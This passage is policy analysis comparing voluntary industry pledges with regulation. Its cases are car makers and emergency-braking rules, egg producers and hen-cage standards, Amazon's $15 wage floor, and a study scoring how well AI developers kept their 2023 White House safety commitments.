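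The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued on 17 January 2025. According to Noble's *Auto lobby sues Biden administration over automatic emergency braking rule*, it represents all the major American makers except Tesla. Its chief executive, John Bozzella, had called the 62 mph requirement "practically impossible" and argued that the rule would make vehicles more expensive and frustrate drivers without doing much for safety. The Alliance praised the technology and pointed to the makers' voluntary commitment when it announced the suit in *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025).

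Some evidence supports the technical objection. NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models found that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. A system that brakes too readily can also be dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect the car to stop. The agency has asked for data on unnecessary braking.

The makers had commercial as well as technical reasons to oppose a strict rule. In the two-firm game, a firm wants a law to stop its rival from undercutting it, but here every significant rival had already kept the pledge. A law at the pledge's level would have changed little, and a stricter one would have raised every maker's costs. A maker with much better automatic braking than its competitors might still have gained from a strict rule, as Arco hoped to gain from cleaner gasoline, but the lobby also had to represent the makers that lagged behind.

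The court put the case on hold in February 2025 because the new administration asked for time to review the rule. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency also feared that makers would be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not legally sell them, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reported that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

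Puller's work on rules that force new technology suggests that makers have less reason to develop the technology quickly if they expect a regulator to ease the rule whenever it falls behind. The slow progress may simply mean that the problem is hard. But makers had spent nearly two years with the rule under review and a lawsuit pending against it, which probably made the investment seem less urgent.

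The extension is still a proposal, open to public comment, and the rule's other main requirements would stay in place. Until the deadline, a maker can legally sell a new car without automatic brakes. The share of Honda's vehicles with the system fell from 96 to 93 per cent in 2022 because of supply problems, and the company faced no legal penalty. IIHS still advises buyers to check that the vehicle they want has the system.

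## Egg producers: a request to Congress for a national cage standard

In 2011 the main association of American egg producers asked Congress for a cage standard nearly twice as generous as its own voluntary one, because it expected voters in one state after another to pass rules it would like even less. American car makers, by contrast, sued to stop a braking rule that was stricter than their pledge.

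### A voluntary standard and a vote in California

No federal law sets how much space a laying hen must have. The Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals, and the Egg Products Inspection Act of 1970 covers egg safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Table Egg Production and Hen Welfare*. In 2011 about 95 per cent of American eggs came from hens in conventional cages, which usually held six to ten birds. A hen typically had 67 square inches, less than a sheet of typing paper, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *U.S. Egg Producers Agree To Phase In Large Cages*.

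That figure was also the minimum in the industry's own programme. United Egg Producers, whose members kept about nine in ten of the country's laying hens, began certifying farms in 2002. Certified farms had to give each caged hen 67 to 86 square inches, depending on the breed, and pass a yearly audit. Most of the industry adopted the standard, but about 50 million of the country's 280 million hens still had only about 48 square inches each, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Groups want national henhousing law*.

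The Humane Society of the United States, the country's largest animal protection group, wanted to abolish cages. In 2008 it sponsored Proposition 2 in California, which nearly 64 per cent of voters approved. From January 2015 farmers there had to give hens room to lie down, stand up, turn around and fully extend their limbs. Michigan passed a similar law in 2009, and Ohio agreed in 2010 to stop farmers from building new conventional cages. Both states acted to head off ballot measures.

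Only 24 states let citizens put a law on the ballot, and Iowa, which had nearly a fifth of the country's hens, is not one of them. But in 2010 California's legislature required all whole eggs sold in the state to meet its standard, wherever the hens lived. New cages would cost farmers in Missouri, who sent about a third of their eggs to California, an estimated $120 million. California could therefore affect farms in states where the Humane Society had little chance of changing the law.

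### What each side gave up

In July 2011 the two organisations agreed to seek a federal law together. Wayne Pacelle, then president of the Humane Society, had visited European farms that were installing enriched cages, which are larger and have perches, nesting boxes and places to scratch. The producers agreed to replace every conventional cage with an enriched one, at an estimated cost of $4 billion.

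The Humane Society accepted that most hens would stay in cages. It also dropped its ballot drives in Oregon and Washington to bar the sale of eggs from farms that broke the new rules, according to Food Safety News' *Who Really Benefits from the Egg Industry Deal?*. It promised not to support measures in other states, or to sue or investigate the association's members. In return it would get a federal law that would also apply in Iowa. The joint announcement, reproduced in Agri Marketing's *HSUS, United Egg Producers Agree on Set of National Standards*, called it the first federal law on the treatment of farm animals.

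The producers wanted a single standard that would not keep changing. Gene Gregory, president of United Egg Producers, said the alternative was differing state rules created by "ballot initiatives our industry cannot win even if we raise millions of dollars". Farmers in California and Michigan also wanted a national standard because they would soon have to compete with cheaper eggs from states that still allowed conventional cages.

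Gregory said the association had decided against asking its members to install enriched cages voluntarily because lawsuits accused it of using its existing space standard to cut egg production and raise prices. The accusation was plausible on its face, since a farmer who gives each hen 67 square inches instead of 48 can fit 28 per cent fewer hens into the same cages. A law would have brought in larger cages without requiring competitors to agree on them. Maxwell and colleagues wanted competition authorities to let firms agree on pollution limits, but the egg case shows a difficulty with that advice, because an agreement that helps hens can also let producers overcharge shoppers.

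The association's executive committee was divided over the deal, its ordinary members never voted on it, and the board members in favour reportedly represented only 45 per cent of the industry.

### The terms of the bill

The 2012 and 2013 bills were almost identical. The table shows the minimum space per hen in a new cage under the U.S. Senate's *Egg Products Inspection Act Amendments of 2013* (2013). Brown hens would have received more space because they are larger.

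| Years after the law took effect | White hens (square inches) | Brown hens (square inches) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78 | 90 |
| 6 | 90 | 102 |
| 9 | 101 | 116 |
| 12 | 113 | 130 |
| 15 | 124 | 144 |

Farmers with older cages would have had four years to provide 67 square inches per white hen and 76 per brown hen, and 15 years to reach the final figures. Conventional cages last 25 to 30 years, so many farmers could have waited to replace theirs until they were nearly worn out. Farms with a single flock of up to 3,000 hens would have been exempt.

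The bill also set targets for the industry as a whole. One required a quarter of all commercial hens to have at least 90 or 102 square inches each, depending on their colour, six years after the bill became law. If the industry missed this target, every cage installed before 1995 would have to provide that much space from 2020. The European car makers' shared target for carbon dioxide had no such penalty. The egg bill's penalty gave farmers with old cages a reason to worry about the industry's progress, though farmers with newer ones could still leave the work to others.

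Within a year, every carton would have had to carry a label showing shoppers whether the eggs came from free-range hens, cage-free hens, hens in enriched cages or caged hens.

The most contentious clause barred states from imposing space or enrichment rules "in addition to or different than those made under this Act", which would have made the federal standard a ceiling. California would have had its own timetable, starting with 116 square inches per white hen in 2015, and the same standard would have applied to eggs sent there from other states. But California could not have set stricter requirements than the federal ones.

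JS West, a Californian producer, already had cages that gave each hen exactly 116 square inches. It built them in 2010 and asked a court to rule that they complied with Proposition 2. The Humane Society argued that the measure required cage-free barns, and the court declined to decide because the state had not yet taken a position. The bill would have made the company's cages legal until the end of 2023, so by supporting it the Humane Society was giving up a claim it had recently made in court.

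JS West also published trial figures showing that 4.2 per cent of hens in enriched cages died, compared with 7.6 per cent in conventional ones. The surviving hens' better output helped to offset a higher feed bill. Like the early adopter in Denicolò's model, the company had offered evidence that a rule would be affordable, but the trial was small and the company had an interest in the result.

A broader study commissioned by United Egg Producers estimated that the law would add $2.6 billion to the industry's investment and six cents to the price of a dozen eggs by 2030. Opponents put the cost at $8 billion to $10 billion. One Minnesota farmer expected to pay $8 million to $9 million to convert a flock of 300,000 hens. An industry analyst thought that farms with fewer than a million hens might have to expand or close. Large farms could therefore have gained market share even though the law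 would have applied to them too.

### Why Congress did not pass it

Support for the bill looked strong at first. When Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced the Senate version in May 2012, she listed more than 100 egg farms among its supporters, according to the Congressional Record (2012). The House version had 153 co-sponsors, and the veterinary association's board endorsed it.

The bill's most powerful opponents came from outside the egg industry. The National Pork Producers Council called it a "dangerous precedent", and the main cattle and general farming associations also campaigned against it. Pig farmers were already under attack for keeping sows in narrow crates, and feared that Congress would regulate them next. The two sponsors had tried to prevent this by limiting the bill to eggs, and reportedly agreed to abandon it if anyone extended it to other animals. That did not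 reassure farmers who objected to any federal law on how they raised livestock.

Welfare groups were divided as well. The Humane Farming Association ran a campaign called "Stop the Rotten Egg Bill", arguing that an enriched cage was still a cage and that the bill would take away citizens' right to vote for something better. In *Egg Products Inspection Act Amendments of 2012*, United Poultry Concerns (2012) also objected that farmers who broke the law would face no criminal penalties.

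The research on hens did not fully support either side. In 2010 a group of animal scientists reviewed 202 articles and concluded that no housing system was ideal. Enriched cages allow more natural behaviour than conventional ones but little exercise. Cage-free barns let hens move freely, but pecking and cannibalism can increase in large flocks. A compromise on enriched cages was therefore defensible on welfare grounds, though writing it into federal law would have made it harder to respond to new evidence.

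The 2012 bills never came to a vote. In 2013 supporters tried to attach the measure to the farm bill, a large package of agricultural laws that Congress renews every few years. Senator Mike Johanns of Nebraska warned that it would "bring the farm bill down". The Senate left the measure out of its version, and a House committee blocked an attempt to add it to the House version.

The House instead approved an amendment by Representative Steve King of Iowa that would have stopped states from imposing their farming standards on products from other states. California could no longer have applied its standards to eggs from Iowa, and the amendment set no national standard to replace them. Congress dropped the amendment too before it passed the final farm bill in early 2014.

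Industry support was therefore not enough to pass a law. The two-firm game includes only the firms that the law would bind, but the egg producers lost largely because of firms in other industries, which had nothing to gain from the bill and feared what might follow it.

The truce between the two sides did not last. According to Fortune (2025), the Humane Society led the 2018 campaign for Proposition 12, another California ballot measure. It had promised in 2011 not to support such campaigns.

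### Company pledges and state laws

While Congress considered enriched cages, the Humane Society was also asking companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The 2011 agreement restricted the group's work on ballot measures and lawsuits, but apparently not these campaigns. Burger King, which had worked with the group since 2007, promised in April 2012 to use only cage-free eggs in its restaurants by 2017.

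A promise of this kind binds the buyer, but the farmer makes most of the investment. A farmer who builds a cage-free barn must trust the restaurant to keep paying more for the eggs. One study for United Egg Producers estimated that these eggs would cost 25 per cent more than eggs from conventional cages. If the restaurant changes its mind, the farmer is left with an expensive barn. The problem would have been worse for a farmer who had installed enriched cages to comply with the federal bill, because a buyer with a cage-free policy would still have refused the eggs.

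State laws also became stricter. In 2013 California accepted cages with 116 square inches per hen, but Proposition 12, which also covers pork and veal, now forbids farmers there to confine laying hens in cages. The Center for Humane Economy, which campaigns for such laws, reports in *Federal Judge Tosses Justice Department Attack on California Laws* that six other states have similar ones. The producers had correctly expected states to keep raising their demands unless Congress stopped them.

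In 2019, the year its original cage rules were due to take effect, Michigan replaced them with a ban on selling eggs from caged hens and gave farmers until the end of 2024 to comply. The state's poultry association says its industry is now fully cage-free (Michigan Public, *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge*, 2026). When the 2011 agreement was signed, about 5 per cent of eggs nationally came from cage-free or free-range hens. The law probably explains much of the change in Michigan, but it may not explain all of it, because companies were also asking for cage-free eggs at the time.

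In 1999 the European Union gave farmers until January 2012 to stop using conventional cages. Despite more than 12 years' notice, 13 member states were in breach when the deadline arrived. The European Commission began legal action against them, and by November only three were still in breach.

In November 2026 a county judge struck down Arizona's cage-free rule, rejecting the state agriculture department's claim of broad authority to regulate such matters (Fischer 2026, *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*). A rule that depends on an agency's general powers is easier to overturn than one that voters or legislators have passed.

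### The lawsuits over California's rules

Opponents challenged California's laws in court when Congress did not override them. Missouri sued in February 2014, and five other states joined. They lost in two federal courts, according to McGraw Hill's *Trump Administration Sues California over Soaring Egg Prices* (2025).

The National Pork Producers Council took a different case, against Proposition 12, to the Supreme Court, arguing that California was unconstitutionally disrupting trade between states. The court upheld the law in 2023. The majority held that the law treated producers inside and outside California alike, and that "virtually all state laws create ripple effects beyond their borders", according to Capital Press' *Trump lawsuit narrows attack on California egg rules* (2025). The court later declined to hear a second challenge from the pork industry, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh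 wanted to take it, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon noted.

Pork producers had helped defeat the egg bill because they wanted no federal rules in their barns. A federal standard for pigs with a similar override clause would have protected them from California's law. Without one, an Iowa pig farmer who wants to sell pork in California must follow rules that California's voters chose.

In July 2025 the federal government sued California over its egg rules. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) argued that the Egg Products Inspection Act already overrides them because it forbids states to set their own standards for the quality or condition of eggs. Defenders of California's laws reply that the Act covers how companies process, pack and label eggs, not how farmers keep hens. The government had argued against such an override in 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's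 *United States of America v. The State of California*.

The failed egg bill also somewhat weakens the government's argument. It would have amended this Act to override state rules on hens' space, which would hardly have been necessary if the Act already overrode them. But because the bill never passed, it is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1970.

No court has yet decided the question in this case. In March 2026 a judge dismissed the suit because the federal government had not shown that California's laws harmed it, and let it file a new complaint. On 2 October a judge in California allowed the challenge to continue, but let the state appeal immediately on whether the government had a right to sue (Atkins 2026, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*). Five days later a judge in Michigan dismissed a similar federal suit for lack of that right. She also left the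 government free to try again (Konnath 2026, *Trump Admin Challenge To Mich. Egg Rules Tossed For Now*).

The government also blames the state laws for high egg prices. CBS News' *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production* reports that a dozen eggs cost an average of $6.22 in March 2025, up from well under $3 in earlier years. But bird flu had killed millions of hens, and prices later fell although California and Michigan kept their laws, so the laws are a poor explanation for the spike. They may still raise prices in normal times, because cage-free eggs cost more to produce. The federal agriculture department (USDA, 2025) objects that Californians can no longer choose cheaper ones.

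Many of the farmers who have to obey these laws now defend them. In 2012 the Association of California Egg Farmers asked a court to strike down Proposition 2 as too vague. By 2026 it had joined the federal case on California's side. Michigan's poultry association was "very happy" when the judge dismissed the suit there, and its director, Nancy Barr, said farmers had spent "millions and millions of dollars" converting their barns. If the courts overturned the sales bans, those farmers would compete with cheaper eggs from caged hens while still paying for the new barns.

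## Amazon's wage floor and its campaign for a higher federal minimum wage

Like the egg producers, the online retailer Amazon turned to Congress, asking for a higher federal minimum wage just as it raised its own. In October 2018 it announced that all its American employees would earn at least $15 an hour from 1 November. Its previous minimum was $11, according to Bicycle Retailer's *Amazon raises its minimum wage to $15* (2018), and the federal minimum was $7.25.

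The new floor covered more than 250,000 employees and over 100,000 seasonal workers, according to Amazon's *New $15 minimum wage is effective beginning this November 1*. It applied to part-time staff, temporary workers hired through agencies, and employees of Amazon's subsidiaries, such as the supermarket chain Whole Foods. Amazon also promised to lobby for a higher federal minimum but left the amount to Congress.

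### Why Amazon raised its pay

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and then its chief executive, said the company had "listened to our critics". One of them was Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who claimed that many Amazon workers needed food stamps, a federal benefit for poor households. Amazon disputed his figures. Fortune (2018) reported that Sanders had proposed a law to make companies that paid less than a living wage reimburse the government for their workers' benefits.

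Amazon also faced pressure from organised labour. In 2012 the Service Employees International Union and other groups launched the Fight for $15, a campaign for higher pay and union representation. Derenoncourt and Weil (2024), in *Voluntary Minimum Wages*, name Amazon among the companies pressured by the campaign and by attempts to organise unions, and note that employers have sometimes raised pay in response to such attempts.

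Amazon needed workers too. Weise (2018), in *Amazon to raise minimum hourly wage to $15 for all U.S. workers*, attributed the decision to a tight labour market as well as to politics, and Amazon was about to recruit for Christmas. Higher pay may even have covered part of its cost. Derenoncourt and Weil cite a study by Emanuel and Harrington, which found that after a large company's warehouse adopted a $15 minimum, fewer workers quit and productivity rose enough to offset the higher wages. These pressures all favoured a raise, so the timing doesn't show which mattered most.

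The raise was smaller than it looked because Amazon also phased out incentive pay and grants of company shares for hourly warehouse and customer service staff, saying that these workers preferred cash. Amazon promised a raise to workers already earning $15 an hour, but a worker whose bonuses and shares had been worth another $1.50 an hour, for example, would have earned less overall if that raise was below $1.50.

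Amazon said the net effect was significantly higher total pay. Derenoncourt and Weil found that total monthly pay, including bonuses and overtime, rose after large retailers adopted $15 minimums. But their data do not include the companies' names, and some workers may have lost pay even though the average rose.

### Whether other employers followed

Bezos invited competitors to match the new wage. If they had to match it to keep their staff, one large employer's pledge could have some of the effect of a higher legal minimum.

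At first, research suggested that this was happening. Derenoncourt, Noelke and colleagues (2021), in *Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages*, studied company minimums at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Costco, using millions of online job advertisements and surveys of employees. They measured each type of job's exposure to Amazon's announcement in a given place by the share of advertisements that had offered less than $15 in the previous year. Advertised pay appeared to rise most where exposure was highest, and the most common response was to match the $15 exactly. NBER's *The Effects of Major Retailers Raising Their Minimum Wages* (2021) gave the main estimate as a 2.3 per cent rise in advertised wages at other firms in the same labour market when Amazon's average wage rose by 10 per cent.

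The researchers later withdrew this finding because they had mistaken a statistical effect, mean reversion, for a response to Amazon. Suppose a firm usually offers about $16, but its only advertisement in the sample before the announcement is for a junior job at $12. The method classes the firm as low-paying. When its next advertisements offer the usual $16, the firm appears to have raised pay sharply. Derenoncourt and colleagues found no evidence of spillovers once they accounted for mean reversion.

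Derenoncourt and Weil then repeated the work with payroll records, which show what firms actually pay. Their data covered about 18 million hourly workers, including those at five retailers that had each employed more than 150,000 people. The researchers could separately study 20 cases in which one of these retailers introduced or raised a company minimum wage.

A company minimum of $15 changes little in a city where the company already pays $15, and a lot where it pays $11. The researchers measured this difference, which they call the gap, as

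gap = Σ N(w) × max(0, M − w) ÷ Σ N(w) × w

where M is the new minimum, N(w) is the number of the retailer's workers in the area who earn the wage w, and the sums cover workers earning less than $30. If ten workers earn $12 and ten earn $15, a $15 minimum adds $30 an hour to a wage bill of $270, so the gap is 11 per cent. That was also the average for the $15 policies in the study.

Pay at the retailers themselves rose by about 10 per cent in an average area after a $15 minimum, close to the rise predicted from the gap. The share of their lower-paid workers who left each month fell by about 15 per cent. Employment of workers earning under $30 an hour rose by 4.6 per cent, because people stayed longer. The retailers did not hire more, and may have hired fewer.

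Competitors' wages did not rise most in areas where the retailer's gap was largest, as they should have if competitors had matched the raises. Derenoncourt and Weil found practically no effect on wages across all other employers in the area, in industries that often exchanged workers with the retailer, or at individual employers that often exchanged workers with it.

If a large retailer raises its average pay by 10 per cent, a worker earning $12 an hour at another firm in the area would gain 2.3 per cent by the 2021 estimate. That is about 28 cents an hour, or roughly $550 over 2,000 hours of work. The payroll study's best estimate is no gain. Even at the top of its likely range for employers that exchange workers with the retailer, the gain is about a quarter of a cent an hour, or $5 a year.

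Other employers apparently didn't need to pay more. They recruited fewer people from the large retailers but more from elsewhere, so their total hiring did not fall. The 2021 study had also estimated that other firms lost between 0.4 and 1.3 per cent of their jobs for every 10 per cent rise in their wages. Since those firms did not raise wages in response, that estimate no longer has a basis.

The newer study provides little evidence about small businesses. The median firm in its data had about 1,900 hourly workers, whereas the typical American firm has fewer than five. A corner shop may find it harder than a large firm to replace a recruit it would once have drawn from a warehouse. The published version of the study, *Voluntary Minimum Wages* (2025), added records from a payroll company and described the spillovers as "small, often economically negligible".

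Large companies may also copy one another nationally, which a comparison between areas would miss. Employers announced 23 company minimums or increases in 2021, when workers were scarce. But Amazon did not start the trend, since Target announced in September 2017 that it would reach $15, a year before Amazon did, according to Derenoncourt and Weil's list, although Target's increase took effect only in 2020.

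Amazon's pledge therefore helped its own workers a lot but did little for workers at other local employers. To that extent, the evidence supports Amazon's argument that raising pay across the country would require a law.

### The campaign in Congress

In July 2019, after the House of Representatives passed the Raise the Wage Act, Amazon urged that it become law, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon reiterates call for higher minimum wage* (2019). The bill would have raised the federal minimum to $15 by 2025. Supporters reintroduced it in January 2021, and in *It's time to raise the federal minimum wage*, Amazon applauded its sponsors by name, including Senator Sanders.

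Amazon advertised its position heavily that year, buying full-page newspaper advertisements and telling readers of Punchbowl News, a Washington newsletter, that the bill would give 32 million workers a raise. The company's *New Ipsos Study Finds 8 in 10 Americans Think the Federal Minimum* publicised a poll reporting that two-thirds of Americans supported a $15 minimum.

In May 2021, Amazon's advertisements filled the home page of the Washington Post, which Bezos owns, according to The Lever's *Bezos Weaponizes The Washington Post Homepage*. Amazon had disclosed spending $40.5 million with the newspaper, but that figure covers far more than the wage campaign.

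The Lever also reported that Amazon was still funding business lobby groups that led the opposition to a higher minimum wage. Such groups lobby on many subjects, so the funding does not prove that Amazon wanted the bill to fail. But Amazon's money was helping both sides, and a company that badly wanted the law could have made its funding conditional on the groups dropping their opposition.

The bill failed again. In November 2021 Amazon wrote that it had spoken to hundreds of federal policymakers over two Congresses and was disappointed that Congress had been unable to pass it. The company had also supported higher state minimums, and listed eight states that had passed laws since its 2018 announcement. Amazon praised states for going beyond the federal minimum, unlike the egg producers, who had asked Congress to stop states from exceeding the federal standard for their industry.

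The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. Dube counts 20 states where the legal minimum stayed at that level from 2010 to 2025 (*A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*). Someone who works 2,000 hours a year earns $14,500 at that wage and $30,000 at $15.

### A level playing field or a burden on competitors

A company that already pays $15 has an obvious reason to want its competitors to pay it too, but it could also be seeking to damage them by raising their costs. *Amazon advocates for new wage policy*, published by the conservative news site The Post Millennial, took the second view, arguing that Amazon could afford a wage that might bankrupt many small businesses.

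If Amazon pays a higher wage than a competitor, the same work costs it more. Suppose that packing an order takes six minutes at both companies. At $15 an hour, Amazon pays $1.50 per order, while a competitor that pays $11 an hour spends $1.10. A $15 federal minimum wage would remove the competitor's 40-cent advantage.

If better machinery instead lets Amazon pack the order in four minutes, it spends $1 even at the higher wage, which is already 10 cents less than its competitor. The law would widen that lead to 50 cents. Amazon's public statements would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require the companies' labour costs per order.

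A $15 federal minimum would have raised costs for Walmart, a very large competitor, in many of its stores, because Walmart had raised its own minimum to only $12 in 2021. The same law would still have raised its costs in 2026, when its starting pay for store workers was $14, according to the Associated Press's *Amazon increases minimum starting hourly wage for full-time core operations employees* (2026). The view that Amazon was targeting small shops is therefore too narrow, though a law could have hurt them too.

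*Small Businesses and the Minimum Wage* (Wursten and Reich, 2023) found that legal minimum wages in the United States raised pay in low-wage industries, especially in small businesses, which supports the claim that small firms bear more of the cost. But the study detected no overall job losses, only modest losses among teenagers in smaller firms.

A $15 minimum would have more than doubled the wage floor in states that still used the federal minimum wage, so the effects of past increases may not be a reliable way to predict its effects. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, projected that the 2021 bill could eliminate 1.4 million jobs by 2025, according to Fox Business' *Amazon endorses $15 minimum wage bill despite CBO projections*.

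A federal $15 minimum wage would also have made it harder for Amazon to keep its workers. People stay at a company that pays $15 partly because other jobs nearby pay less. If every employer had to pay $15, Amazon would lose some of that advantage unless it raised its pay again. This counts a little against the view that Amazon only wanted to hurt its competitors, because the law would also have led to more resignations at its own warehouses.

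Amazon's position on exemptions would be better evidence of its motive. A company that mainly wanted to stop Walmart from undercutting it could accept a lower minimum or a slower timetable for small firms, while one that wanted to weaken small competitors would oppose both. If Amazon had backed a minimum above its own starting wage, that would also be revealing. By the time it expressed disappointment in November 2021, its average starting wage was $18, so a $15 minimum in 2025 would have added little to its wage bill.

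### Delivery drivers and later pay rises

Amazon's announcement covered its own employees and agency workers. It did not mention self-employed drivers or those employed by the separate companies that deliver parcels for Amazon. A customer who saw the $15 advertisements could easily have assumed that their delivery driver was earning that wage.

A company can extend its wage floor to other firms' workers. Facebook, for example, set a $15 minimum for employees of its contractors and suppliers in 2015, according to Derenoncourt and Weil's list. A federal minimum would cover drivers employed by a delivery company regardless of what Amazon had promised. It would not help self-employed drivers, because wage law generally does not protect them.

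Amazon raised its own minimum pay well above its original pledge, even though Congress never passed the higher federal minimum wage the company had asked for. In September 2026 it raised minimum starting pay for full-time warehouse and delivery workers by $1, to $20 an hour. CBS News' *Amazon raising starting pay to $20 an hour* reported that average pay for these workers would reach about $24. KIRO 7's *Amazon raises minimum pay for warehouse workers to $20 an hour* (2026) reported that the company put the cost at more than $1.5 billion and that its minimum starting pay had risen by over 17 per cent in three years.

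The $20 figure applies to a narrower group than the 2018 floor, which also covered part-time and seasonal staff. It is also not clearly generous for warehouse work. Walmart says starting pay in its warehouses and the rest of its supply network averages $24.75, although an average will be higher than a minimum.

Amazon kept its pledge during years when it would probably have had to raise pay anyway. Derenoncourt and Weil liken the company minimums of 2021 and 2022 to an arms race for workers, who were quitting and changing jobs at high rates. A recession in which competitors could hire plenty of people at $11 would have tested the pledge much harder.

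## Frontier AI developers: what they pledged to governments and how much of it they did

In July 2023, Amazon and six other AI developers made promises to the White House. These were much harder for outsiders to check than Amazon's wage pledge, which a warehouse worker can compare with a payslip. More joint pledges followed, most recently in September 2026, after AI systems had broken into other companies' computers that summer.

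### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration announced the first commitments on 21 July 2023. The signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises. Companies would red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also mark AI-generated images and sound, and publish a report on each significant new model, including the results of safety tests. Finally, they would study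 harms to society, such as discrimination, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

In the July version, promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so they did not apply to companies whose models trailed the leaders'. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. This extended the promises to trailing companies but still excluded cheaper models slightly weaker than a company's best.

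Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had not said how test results would affect their decisions to release models. A company could test a model, find it dangerous and release it anyway without violating the commitments. The chemical industry's codes likewise required procedures but not results.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text doesn't specify which country's regulations would count or who would decide whether they covered enough. Still, the companies presented the commitments as a temporary measure until regulation arrived, whereas the appliance makers whom Maxwell and colleagues quoted wanted to avoid regulation. A temporary measure can also make regulation seem less urgent, and Ee and O'Brien thought it too early to tell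 whether the commitments would help or block it.

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger (2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*) that President Biden followed it with an executive order because the administration knew voluntary promises would not be enough. President Trump revoked the order after he took office, but nobody withdrew the pledge. No official body was responsible for checking whether companies kept it, and the only penalty for breaking it was bad publicity.

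### How the signers scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signers. It divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, based on the wording of the commitments. The promise about model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company stored the weights securely, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it.

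A company got a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. The whole team then discussed the rest, where the two had disagreed mostly because the commitments were vague or it was unclear how they applied to a particular company.

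The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Promise | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and sound | 92 |
| Publish reports on new models | 64 |
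| Research harms to society | 55 |
| Share information about risks | 53 |
| Red-team models | 35 |
| Help with society's greatest problems | 35 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34 |
| Protect model weights | 23 |

The score for marking images and sound is inflated because eight of the companies got all four points despite making no models that produced either. Removing those 32 points and the questions they belong to lowers the average across all promises from 53 to 50 per cent.

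The score for securing model weights is 23 per cent in the study's detailed results but 17 per cent in its summary, because Palantir gets full marks in the first and none in the second. It is the weakest result either way. Ten other companies, including Meta and Nvidia, get no marks. The promise matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Some of those companies may protect their weights well but keep quiet about it, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. The study's main limit is that it measures what companies disclose and can miss much of what they do. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rewards, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports, yet eight companies scored zero there too. Outside researchers also need to know that a company will not sue them for probing its systems, and Wang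 and colleagues cite earlier work that found companies' policies on this unclear.

The lack of public evidence is most informative for the pledge to report on new models, because that was a promise to publish. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published the results of safety evaluations by the end of 2024, so readers of the other 11 companies' documents could not learn how safe their models were. Those 11 had not necessarily broken the pledge. Some may have released no model powerful enough to count, and the text let companies withhold findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.

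Even OpenAI missed two points on reporting, one for its main model's limitations and one for the model's suitable uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every kind of risk listed in the commitments. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Wang and colleagues rejected some companies' explanations. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information because it published material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers gave it credit for that under public reporting, but held that sharing information with other companies or governments required more than publishing it. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for finding security flaws, but did not specify that they covered its AI systems. Anthropic kept a web page that listed each of its commitments and what it had done to meet it. The researchers recommended that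 other developers do the same, though such a page gives only the company's own account.

The scoring was generous in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers credited any constructive step because the commitment to "protecting children" included no basis for weighing one practice against another. Each question also counted equally, so a company received the same credit for supporting a training scheme for workers as for having a programme to catch insiders who might steal a model.

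### Whether signing made a difference

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. The two-month head start explains little of this gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. Because of this selection effect, the gap doesn't measure what the pledge achieved.

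Inflection's result supports their suspicion. It signed in July with the others but scored 37 per cent. The other six July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded five days after the White House announcement. Amazon and Meta joined it in 2024. Members averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for non-members. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, since it publishes technical advice on keeping them, but its members were also among the richest companies on the list and the ones training the most capable models.

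The study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for developers that never signed, so a company that had always red-teamed its models would get the same points as one that started because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that signers of future pledges publish a report after six months, partly so readers can see what changed.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

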